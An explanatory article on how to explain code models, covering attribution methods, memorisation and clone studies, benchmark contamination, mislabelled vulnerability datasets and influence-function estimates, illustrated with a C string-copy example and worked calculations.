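# Explaining code models through their training data and through their internals

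## What code models are and where an explanation can look

A code model is a machine-learning system that takes source code as input or produces it. Programmers use code models to complete a line as they type, write a function from a description in English, summarise an unfamiliar file, or find code that is likely to be faulty or insecure. Most recent code models are large neural networks, which return an answer without the reasons for it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, October 2025) defines explainability as the degree to which a human observer can understand the reasons behind a model's decision. Researchers look for those reasons in the model's training examples, in parts of the program it was given, and in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some would rather replace the network with a simpler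 model that a person can read.

### Tasks and models

Much of the research concerns five tasks. In method naming, the model predicts a function's name from its body. In defect prediction, it estimates the probability that a file or a commit (a recorded set of changes) contains a bug. In vulnerability detection, it looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In summarisation, it writes a comment describing what a piece of code does, and in generation, it writes code.

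Defect prediction and vulnerability detection usually produce a yes-or-no answer, so an explanation has one score to account for. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) places classification among the easiest tasks to explain for this reason, and generation among the hardest because generated output is difficult to evaluate objectively. Generating a function of a hundred tokens also involves a hundred successive choices, each of which could have its own explanation.

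The following C function, invented for illustration, copies a string into a buffer:

```c
int set_name(char *dst, size_t cap, const char *src) {
    if (strlen(src) >= cap)
        return -1;
    strcpy(dst, src);
    return 0;
}
```

A code model can receive this function in several forms. The simplest is a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text such as `strcpy`, an opening bracket, `dst` and a comma. Many current models split long names further, so `set_name` may become two or three tokens. The abstract syntax tree, or AST, represents the code's grammatical structure. In this function's tree, one branch is an `if` statement with a comparison beneath it. Data flow records where values come from and where they go. Here, the value of `src` enters as a parameter and reaches both `strlen` and `strcpy`.

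The oldest models used little of this. An n-gram model counts how often each token follows the few tokens before it in a collection of programs, and predicts the next token from these counts. Many defect predictors are logistic regressions, decision trees or random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees). Their inputs are code metrics, such as the number of lines a commit adds or the number of developers who have changed a file, rather than the code itself.

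Neural networks brought more of the program's structure into the input. code2vec, from 2019, takes paths between leaves of the AST, turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and combines the vectors with learned weights to predict a method's name. Graph networks treat parts of the program as points joined by edges, which can represent grammatical relations or data flow. The network repeatedly updates each point's vector using its neighbours' vectors, so information can travel from the length check to the copy.

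CodeBERT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2020, is a Transformer, the architecture most language models now use. A Transformer is a stack of layers. At each layer, the network has one vector for each token, called a hidden state, and computes the next layer's vectors by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each of the others. The hidden state at `strcpy` in the upper layers can therefore carry information about the check two lines earlier.

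CodeBERT learns in two stages. During pre-training, it processes many functions and their documentation and learns to recover missing or replaced tokens, which requires no human labels. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as a set of functions labeled vulnerable or safe. The model can learn a mistaken pattern at either stage, so finding the source requires searching the data used at that stage.

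Large language models predict the next token at a much greater scale, and can take on many tasks from a written instruction alone. A *survey on language models for code* describes code models as following the same course that natural language processing had already taken, from statistical models and recurrent networks to pre-trained Transformers and large language models. The older families are still in use, and much of the evidence about explanation comes from them.

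### One wrong warning

Suppose a detector built on CodeBERT gives `set_name` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable. The function `strcpy` is considered unsafe because it copies without checking whether the destination has room, but here the code checks before calling it. If `cap` is the true size of `dst`, the copy fits and the warning is wrong.

A programmer might begin with input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. The simplest method removes or replaces a token and runs the detector again. If replacing `strcpy` with a neutral name lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, `strcpy` scores 0.6. If removing the length check changes nothing, the check scores zero, and the programmer has good reason to suspect that the detector's output depends on the function's name and not on the check.

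That doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the guard or detected it but didn't use it. To find out, a researcher has to examine the internals, meaning the network's weights and the hidden states it computes for this input. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, can test whether the state at `strcpy` contains information about the preceding length check. Even if it does, the detector may not rely on that information. One way to test this is to replace the hidden state with the one from an unguarded version of the same function and see whether the probability changes.

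Neither procedure explains how the detector came to behave this way. Perhaps nearly every function containing `strcpy` in the fine-tuning set was labeled "vulnerable". The name would then be a shortcut feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset without being the reason the label is correct. Training data attribution tries to find the responsible examples by scoring how much each one contributed to the output. In principle, one could measure this by retraining the detector without an example and comparing the two probabilities. Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining.

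Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper first titled *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, put these procedures into one framework. They distinguish feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, where a component may be a neuron, a layer or a larger part of the network. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x. With direct removal or alteration, the scores are:

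- for feature i: φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without feature i)
- for training example j: ψⱼ(x) = f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x), where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without example j
- for component k: γₖ(x) = f(x) − fₖ(x), where fₖ is the model with component k altered

The three formulas have the same form and the same weaknesses. If a function contains two dangerous calls and either is enough to trigger the warning, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero. Two copies of the same training example can mask each other's effects in the same way. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts, but they take much more computation. Zhang and colleagues show how two other techniques are used in all three types of attribution: gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, and linear approximations,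 which fit a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour.

They also argue that no single type is sufficient. For example, feature attribution may give no sign that a model relies on a sensitive feature, while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode a biased pattern. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but the `strcpy` case supports their argument, since a developer who knows only that the token mattered cannot tell whether to correct labels, add guarded examples or alter the network. They also report the opposing view that the three lines of research arose for different purposes and may still benefit from separate development. The shared scheme also has gaps. For example, sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, belong to component attribution but use none of the three techniques in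 their usual form.

### What an explainer needs access to

Input attribution always produces a set of scores on the input, but some methods need access to the model's internals and others work from outside. *Explainable AI for SE* (Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues, 2023) classes attention and integrated gradients as white-box techniques because both use the model's internals. Perturbation is a black-box technique that changes the input and observes the output, so it needs only the ability to query the model. LIME, for example, runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values for the input's features.

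The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) makes the same division, listing feature attribution as both model-specific and model-agnostic. The difference determines which models a researcher can study. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which removes or changes high-level parts of an input and measures how similar the new output is to the old one. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it works on proprietary models whose weights and gradients are unavailable outside the company.

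White-box methods have their own difficulty with code. Integrated gradients moves step by step from an empty input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. In an image, a half-dark pixel is still a pixel, but as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues point out, there is no natural midpoint between a zero token and a token of code.

Training data attribution requires the training examples, which may be unavailable even when the weights are public. An outsider with only query access can still measure which tokens affected the wrong warning, but cannot directly examine the hidden states or retrain the detector with a suspect example removed.

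The kind of access people want also depends on their work. An explanation of what a neuron does is more useful to someone repairing a detector than to someone deciding whether to dismiss one of its warnings. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language systems, and found that researchers outside natural language processing rarely used explanations of internal components.

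### Scope, timing and faithfulness

An explanation of the warning about `set_name` is local because it concerns one input. A global explanation describes behaviour over many inputs, such as the detector flagging nearly every call to `strcpy` whether or not a check precedes it. One local result cannot establish such a pattern, since another function may trigger the warning for a different reason. *Enabling Global Human Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2026) argues that explanation methods for code models often provide only local, token-level insights, without a global analysis that developers can understand.

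Most of the methods above are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure is used to explain a model already trained for accuracy. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. Cao and colleagues reproduce a tree that predicts whether developers will reopen a bug report. One of its branches predicts "reopened" if the fix took more than 13.9 days and the last status was "Resolved Fixed". The tree computes its prediction by following these conditions, so readers can see the reason without a separate explanation. Whether such models can match deep networks on code is a separate empirical question.

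A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what determined the output, whereas its plausibility is how sensible it seems to a reader. For example, a tool might accompany the warning about `set_name` with the sentence "the copy may exceed the buffer". A programmer would recognise this as a sensible concern about `strcpy`, but if the detector reacted only to the name, the sentence misreports the cause. A faithful explanation would attribute the warning to the name alone, which would sound foolish but give the programmer useful information about the detector.

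*A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024), the longer preprint of the 2025 review, lists these two qualities as separate evaluation measures. It defines "correctness" as faithfulness to the black box, which some studies call fidelity, and "coherence" as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. An explanation can score high on one without scoring high on the other.

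### What researchers have studied

Two systematic reviews have surveyed this research. Mohammadkhani and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2022 and kept 24 of the 869 search results. Cao and colleagues started from 92,783 results and kept 108 studies, which were published between 2012 and 2024 and cover 23 software engineering tasks.

| Task | Mohammadkhani and colleagues (24 studies) | Cao and colleagues (108 studies) |
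|---|---|---|
| Defect prediction | 11 | 19 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0 | 14 |
| Malware or anomaly detection | 0 | 12 |
| Code understanding | no such category | 11 |
| Code generation | 1 | 7 |
| Code summarisation | 1 | 3 |

The reviews searched different venues with different criteria, so the columns do not measure growth exactly. Still, vulnerability detection went from absent to second place, and Cao and colleagues say that tasks started to become more varied and complex in 2021. Classification remains dominant, with defect prediction, vulnerability detection and malware or anomaly detection together making up about 42% of the studies they reviewed. Generation, the task most programmers now use code models for, has a small share.

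The earlier review covered mostly older models. Random forests appeared nine times and decision trees seven, while CodeBERT appeared three times and code2vec once. Fifteen of the models could be interpreted directly, and only nine needed a post-hoc method. In the later review, about 34% of the studies used ready-made tools such as LIME and SHAP, and 23% used directly interpretable models. Another 20% drew on domain knowledge, for example by predicting the type of a vulnerability or retrieving similar reports. Attention was used in 10%, and the remaining 13% used methods tailored to a particular task or network.

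These shares are a poor measure of how often researchers look inside a network, because the review discusses probing under attention. The domain-knowledge group is also mixed. A text describing a weakness can help a developer fix it, but if a separate model writes the text, the text need not reflect whatever produced the warning.

Nearly four in five of the 108 studies mainly propose a new technique, but testing has lagged behind. According to the preprint, about 60% compare their method with no baseline, and nearly a third evaluate it only with anecdotes or user studies. A user study alone can show that programmers like an explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful.

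Both reviews also predate much of the work on the internals of large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, claims the first use of sparse autoencoders to separate the features that a network packs together when it represents code. The reviews also give training data less prominence than their age alone would explain. The 2025 review sorts techniques into five groups, and Calderon and Reichart divide the interpretation of language models into seven families, but none of these groups or families is devoted to tracing an output to training examples.

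## Inspecting the training corpus for copies, bad labels and shortcuts

Researchers can learn a good deal about a code model from its training data, without examining its weights. If the model writes code, they can search the data for the same code. The detector that flagged `set_name` returns only a probability, so there is no output text to search for, but researchers can check whether its training labels are correct and which patterns occur alongside them. These checks show what a model could have learned, and it usually takes further evidence to establish that the model did learn it.

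### Duplicates and clones

Developers copy code between projects, so a corpus collected from GitHub contains many functions more than once, often with small edits. If a function in the test set has a near copy in the training set, a model can complete it from memory, and its score will overstate how well it handles new code. Miltiadis Allamanis examined this problem in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2019), and other researchers have adopted his filter for near-duplicates. The filter measures the share of tokens two functions have in common, first counting each distinct token once and then counting repetitions. It treats the functions as duplicates if both shares exceed chosen thresholds.

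The number of methods that remain after filtering depends heavily on the thresholds. In *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022) applied the filter to 841,318 Java methods. About 838,000 remained with thresholds of 80% for distinct tokens and 70% for all tokens, but only 273,000 remained when the thresholds were lowered to 30% and 20%.

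They used the filtered sets to measure how often a completion model copies its training data. They started from T5, a Transformer pre-trained on about two million Java methods, and fine-tuned one version on each of four filtered sets. Each version then filled in missing blocks of two to six statements. A clone detector compared the predictions with the training data and reported Type-1 clones, which are exact copies, and Type-2 clones, which have the same structure but may use different identifiers and types. For example, copying `set_name` and renaming `dst` to `buffer` would produce a Type-2 clone.

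About 10% of the predictions were Type-1 clones and about 80% were Type-2 clones, but both rates fell quickly as predictions got longer. For the version that copied most, 12.5% of predictions with at least two statements were Type-1 clones, compared with 2.3% of those with at least three and 0.1% of those with at least five. The Type-2 rate fell from about 80% to about 2.5% over the same range.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of copying, because two lines of Java that differ from a training example in all their names may share only a common idiom with it. One example in the study is a standard template for converting a string to an integer, which many programmers would write in much the same way without copying it. A Type-1 clone of five statements would be much better evidence, but the models produced almost none.

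The versions trained on data with more near-duplicates generally produced more Type-1 clones. But their training sets were also larger, which gave the clone detector more code to match, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of size.

A more troubling result is that correct predictions made up 11% to 13% of the Type-1 clones but only about 3% of all predictions, even under the strictest filter. Two methods can differ enough to pass the filter and still share the block the model has to predict, so removing duplicate methods doesn't guarantee that the answers are absent from the training data.

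Research on larger models soon gave reason to doubt Ciniselli and colleagues' conclusion that tools able to write entire functions were very unlikely to copy code.

### Memorisation, size and frequency

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, define memorisation in terms of a model f and its training data D. A string s is memorised if it occurs in D and some prompt p makes the model produce it:

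∃p such that s ∈ f(p) and s ∈ D

Taken literally, this would count `a = 1`, so they accepted only Type-1 clones of at least six lines. They studied CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on about five million Python files. They prompted it with only the start-of-document marker and collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, which contained 40,125 distinct memorised snippets. On average, about 57% of CodeParrot's outputs contained memorised code, compared with 43% for a version with 110 million parameters.

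These rates are far above those for T5, partly because the task was different. Without a prompt, a model tends to write the beginning of a file, where licences and import statements appear. When Yang and colleagues classified 381 of the memorised snippets by hand, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained imports. They then prompted CodeParrot with function headers from files it had not seen, which is closer to how programmers use such a model. In a new sample of 381 snippets, the number containing method calls rose from 25 to 60 and the number containing exception handling rose from 9 to 32.

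The two studies measure copying differently, so output length affects their results in opposite directions. Raising CodeParrot's limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the number of distinct memorised snippets from 26,420 to 61,787, since a longer output has more places where a six-line match can begin. Longer predictions from T5 were less likely to be clones, since a longer output is less likely to match as a whole.

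Snippets that occurred more often in CodeParrot's training data also occurred more often in its outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This fits the idea that repetition causes memorisation, although the most repeated snippets are often formulaic and would be easier to predict even without repetition.

Under a narrower definition, a string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that preceded it there. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) built a test on this definition in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*. They took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 for which CodeGen-2B-Mono, a code model from Salesforce, could produce the last 50 tokens from the first 100. They then gave each model under test only the middle 50 tokens and checked whether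 it produced the last 50 exactly.

CodeGen-Mono reproduced 10% of the passages with 350 million parameters, 30% with 2 billion, 38% with 6 billion and 47% with 16 billion. The increase with size is more informative than the percentages themselves. The passages were chosen because a related model could already reproduce them, so the 47% is not an estimate of how much of its training data the largest model has memorised.

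The kind of content also mattered. Counts from the study imply that the largest model reproduced about 69% of the passages made up of dictionaries and similar data, but 44% of those containing ordinary program logic, compared with 38% and 6% for the smallest model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that dictionaries and similar data are too dense in information for a model to generalise from. No rule would supply the next entry in a table of arbitrary values, for example, so it is harder to guess than the end of a typical loop.

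Yang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a similar test with English text on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data is public. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 72.8% of the passages when trained on the full data and 71.8% when trained on deduplicated data. One possible reason is that the deduplication removed whole files, so a licence header repeated in thousands of otherwise different files would remain. The developers also made more passes over the smaller dataset, which restored some of the repetition.

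The English test also provides a control, GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. Its largest version, with about 1.6 billion parameters, reproduced only 1.8% of the passages, while Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters reproduced 49.7%. This suggests that a model can rarely reproduce 50 tokens exactly unless it saw the text in training.

That exposure may have happened long before the model was trained on code. CodeGen's training began with a mostly English corpus, moved to several programming languages, and ended with Python. The 2-billion-parameter model reproduced 57.5% of the English passages after the first stage, 31.0% after the second and 20.2% after the third. A search of only the Python data would find no source for the passages it still reproduced.

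### Benchmark contamination

Benchmarks for code generation often consist of published problems with published solutions, and both can end up in a training corpus. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched two public corpora for the solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and to 500 problems from another set, MBPP. The corpora were the Pile, used to train Pythia and CodeGen-NL, and StarCoderData, used to train StarCoderBase.

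They first slid a window across the files and measured how many single-character edits would turn each stretch of text into the solution. For the 500 closest matches, they also compared abstract syntax trees to recognise solutions with different variable names. They kept the higher of the two scores and took a score of 100 to mean that the model had probably seen the solution. By this measure, the Pile contained 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions and 3.6% of the MBPP solutions. StarCoderData contained 18.9% and 20.8%, even though it came from a dataset already filtered for both benchmarks by string matching.

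Removing the matched problems lowered every model's score:

| Model | Benchmark | Problems removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | MBPP | 20.8% | 41.6% | 33.8% |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | HumanEval | 18.9% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| Pythia-12B | MBPP | 3.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Pythia-12B | HumanEval | 12.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | MBPP | 3.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
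| CodeGen-NL-16B | HumanEval | 12.2% | 14.6% | 8.3% |

Riddell and colleagues compared models trained on different corpora to test whether the drop occurred because the removed problems were easier. Simple functions are easier to write and also more likely to appear on GitHub. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems and 21.7% of the rest. If those 104 problems had been easier in general, CodeGen-NL should have done better on them too.

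The comparison is less helpful for HumanEval. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 48.4% of the 31 problems matched in StarCoderData and 6.8% of the others, but the Pile also contained solutions to 16 of those 31. The gap could therefore reflect easier problems, exposure to their solutions, or both.

StarCoderBase failed some problems even though similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data. In one, the task was to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution is `return (N - 1)`. The model wrote a function that rounded n down to a multiple of ten unless n was already a multiple of ten. Code as short as the correct answer occurs in many settings, which Riddell and colleagues suggest makes it hard for a model to connect it with a particular description.

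### Searching for the source of generated code

A programmer can use the same kind of search to look for the source of a suggestion, perhaps because the original code's licence requires attribution. This is difficult mainly because the corpus is large and the model makes small changes when it adapts code to a new setting.

OLMoTrace, a tool that traces language model output to training data, handles the first difficulty with a suffix array, a sorted index of text positions that makes exact strings quick to find. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens. However, it looks for long verbatim matches, so renaming a single variable splits a match in two.

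Winnowing, an older technique for detecting plagiarism, handles renaming better. It strips out comments and spacing, divides the code into overlapping strings of a few characters, and turns each string into a number called a hash. It keeps only the smallest hash from each short run, and these hashes form the code's fingerprint. Changing one name alters only the hashes around it. However, search time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus.

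Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, combine Winnowing with vector search. They trained a network to give similar vectors to a fragment and the full snippet it came from. Their system, HybridSourceTracker, finds the 100 snippets with vectors closest to the query's, then ranks them by fingerprint. The vector search takes little longer in a large collection than in a small one.

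They measured how high each method ranked the true source, using the mean reciprocal rank. A source ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries. With 100,000 snippets to search and fragments of 60 tokens, the hybrid scored 89.6% and Winnowing alone 84.2%. OLMoTrace scored 44.3% on fragments with renamed identifiers. With fragments of only seven tokens, OLMoTrace scored higher than the hybrid, at 26.1% against 10.5%. Fragments that short seldom contain a renamed identifier, and exact matching works well when there is none.

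These fragments came from files in the collection, with some names replaced by random strings, so each had a known source, which code written by a model may not have. Gurioli and colleagues left out heavily edited clones and clones with the same function but different code, because such code may generalise over many sources. They also state that their system does not establish that a similarity results from memorisation.

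Suppose a model writes the length check from `set_name` and a search finds the same two lines in 400 files. The match shows that the lines were available during training, but not which of the files mattered, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing. The model might have produced the check from other C code in its training data even if all 400 files had been missing. That is less likely when the match is longer and more unusual, as the comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia suggests, but the direct test would be to train the model again without the matching files. Riddell and colleagues considered this for their benchmarks and found it too expensive. Influence functions exist largely to avoid such retraining.

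A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The model may have renamed or reorganised what it copied, or the source may be in a part of the data that nobody searched. Riddell and colleagues looked for only one solution to each problem and searched only the GitHub portion of the Pile and the Python portion of StarCoderData, so they describe their counts as minimums. A model can also depend on its training data without copying from it. A detector that has learned from thousands of functions to associate `strcpy` with danger may wrongly flag `set_name`, even if none of those functions resembles it.

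The Stack v2, the corpus behind StarCoder2, makes tracing easier because it records each file's repository, detected licences and permanent identifier in the Software Heritage archive. When a developer keeps a model's training data private, researchers can only use substitutes. Yang and colleagues ranked outputs from StarCoder and InCoder, a model from Facebook, by statistical signs of memorisation and searched GitHub for the top 100 from each. They found exact matches for 75 of the StarCoder outputs and 81 of the InCoder outputs. These rates apply only to the highest-ranked outputs, and GitHub at the time of the search only approximated the models' training data.

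### Wrong labels in vulnerability datasets

For a detector, the label attached to each function matters as much as the code. The labels in the main vulnerability datasets come from commits that fixed a security flaw, rather than from inspecting every function by hand. Every function changed by such a commit was labelled vulnerable in its earlier form. This method takes little effort and produces thousands of examples, but a security fix often changes functions that were never at fault.

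Croft and colleagues, in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, estimated that at least 20% of the labels in the Devign dataset and 45.7% of those in BigVul were inaccurate. They also found duplicated functions, some with contradictory labels. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) cite these results in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* and also checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and a newer dataset, DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read each function, the commit that changed it and any published report of the flaw, spending up to 15 minutes on each decision. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

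| Dataset | Actually vulnerable | Not a security fix | Changed as a consequence of the fix | Unrelated change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 13 | 29 | 19 | 0 |
| Devign | 47 | 27 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 1 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

About half of the errors come from changes made as a consequence of the fix. Suppose `set_name` had lacked the parameter `cap`, and a developer repaired it by adding the parameter and the check. Every function that calls `set_name` would then need an extra argument, and the dataset would label all of those callers vulnerable. Devign's main problem is instead that it includes commits that fixed no vulnerability, because it was built by searching commit messages for keywords to identify security fixes.

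Croft and colleagues considered about 80% of Devign's labels accurate, while Risse and colleagues considered only 47% accurate. The first estimate may be higher partly because Croft and colleagues checked functions with both labels, and a "secure" label is more likely to be right than a "vulnerable" one. They also accepted a "vulnerable" label on a function that merely called a vulnerable one.

### Whether a function alone can show that it is vulnerable

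Even a correctly labelled function may not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable, which is the problem that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* is named for. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide from a single function alone whether it contained a vulnerability. The two researchers who had confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable therefore checked whether anyone could recognise the flaw in each from the function alone. They found no function for which this was possible.

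One of their examples, a function from the machine learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a parameter named `num_splits`. It crashes if another function passes it zero, but its code alone isn't enough to tell whether any caller can pass zero. Across the datasets, 40% to 47% of the confirmed vulnerabilities depended on the arguments a caller passed in, and 43% to 52% depended on the behaviour of another function. The rest involved global variables, type declarations or the system the program ran on.

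The same applies to functions labelled secure, many of which would be vulnerable with a different caller. Risse and colleagues estimate that over 90% of functions, across both labels, cannot be classified without further context. `set_name` is an example, since a caller could pass a `cap` larger than the buffer.

A detector that fell short of this strict standard could still be useful. A reviewer who sees an unchecked `strcpy` can reasonably call it risky before looking at the callers, and a model could learn to rank functions by risk in the same way. But the datasets contain yes-or-no labels that depend on code outside the input, so a model that scores very highly must be relying on something other than the flaw.

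### Shortcuts and the word-count classifier

To find out whether such a source existed, Risse and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the number of times each word occurred in a function. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Moving the call to `strcpy` in `set_name` above the length check would make the function dangerous but leave the word counts unchanged, so this classifier could not tell the two versions apart.

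Risse and colleagues compared the word-count classifier's results with the best published scores, which were 67.9% on Devign, 96.5% on BigVul and 48.3% on DiverseVul. They mostly used F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions found. They report that the classifier performed about as well as leading detectors.

The Devign score is also less impressive than it looks because vulnerable functions make up 47.9% of that dataset. A program that flagged every function would reach an F1 of about 65% on a test set with the same balance. On BigVul, where only 4.5% of functions are labeled vulnerable, the same program would score below 9%. A high score on BigVul therefore requires information about the labels, and word counts evidently provide a good deal of it.

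Project-specific names are one likely source of shortcuts. The 100 functions that Risse and colleagues drew from Devign came from only two projects, compared with 25 for BigVul and 60 for DiverseVul. If one project contributes more vulnerable functions than another, any name that occurs only in that project helps predict the label. A random split puts functions from the same project in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut still works on the test set but fails when someone uses the detector on a new project.

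The experiment proves that the datasets contain shortcuts, but not that a particular neural detector uses them. Risse and colleagues sometimes say that detectors do rely on such features, but the word-count classifier is a separate model, and a network could reach a similar score by other means. An earlier study by Risse and Böhme provides better evidence about the networks themselves. It found that detectors did barely better than random guessing at telling a vulnerable function from its patched version. The two versions come from the same project and share most of their words, so most shortcuts don't help distinguish them.

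## Estimating which training examples caused an output

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected an output is to retrain the model without it, which is called leave-one-out retraining. If leaving one function out of the fine-tuning set lowered the probability for `set_name` from 0.9 to 0.7, that function would account for 0.2 of the probability behind the warning.

Testing every function this way is rarely practical. Devign contains about 22,000 functions, so a full search would take about 22,000 rounds of fine-tuning. Each round would also need several repeats, because the random order of the examples can make two runs on the same data differ by more than one function's effect. Most methods instead use gradients to estimate the result of retraining, which takes far less computation.

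### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics to machine learning. They calculate how the trained parameters would change if a training example were given slightly more weight, instead of removing the example.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on example z with parameters θ. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R. Suppose z now gets a small extra weight ε. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

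∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient at a test example t gives the estimated change in the loss on t:

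change in L(t) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on t, so z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful.

The gradient at z measures how strongly that example pushes the parameters to change. It is small for an example the model already fits well and can be large for an outlier. The gradient at t shows which parameter changes matter for the test example. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other training examples constrain the parameters. Where they constrain them only loosely, a small gradient at z has a large effect. Koh and Liang showed why this term is needed with a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens. Every training image of a seven appeared to help with a test image of a seven when they left the term out, but many of those images turned out to be harmful when they included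 it.

A small case shows how the estimate can go wrong. Take the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) and fit the line y = θx by least squares:

θ = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 = 1.643

Without the third point, θ is 5/5 = 1, so removing it changes θ by −0.643. For the influence estimate, let the loss be half the squared error. The line misses the third point by 6 − 3 × 1.643 = 1.071, so the gradient of its loss is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The total curvature over the three points is 14, so the estimated change in θ is −3.214/14 = −0.230.

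The estimate has the right sign but is only about a third of the true change, because the formula holds the curvature fixed. Removing the third point also removes 9 of the 14 units of curvature, and dividing by the remaining 5 gives the true change of −0.643. In a larger dataset, a single point supplies a much smaller share of the curvature, so the estimate is closer. With 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of (3,6) changes θ by −0.00231, and the estimate is −0.00230.

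A network with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, so Koh and Liang avoid constructing it. They approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but neither is generally true of deep networks.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining a logistic regression model, which meets the conditions, on images of handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They ran a similar test with 100 images on a small neural network, but continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

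### TracIn and datamodels

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. It uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which changes the loss on t by about −η∇L(z)·∇L(t). TracIn adds up these contributions over the checkpoints θₖ, with the sign reversed so that helpful examples score above zero:

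TracIn(z, t) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(t, θₖ)

TracIn needs no Hessian, but its score can disagree with leave-one-out retraining about whether an example helped or hurt. Suppose training of the line above starts at θ = 0 and the test point is (4,4), which a line with θ = 1 fits perfectly. At the start, the gradients of the third training point and the test point are −18 and −16. Their product, 288, is positive because a step on the third point raises θ and reduces the test error. At the end of training, the gradients are −3.214 and 10.286, with a product of −33. If both checkpoints have the same learning rate, the total is positive and the third point counts as helpful. But retraining without it would bring θ to 1 and the test error to zero. The methods disagree because the TracIn score includes an early improvement that the other two points would have produced without the third.

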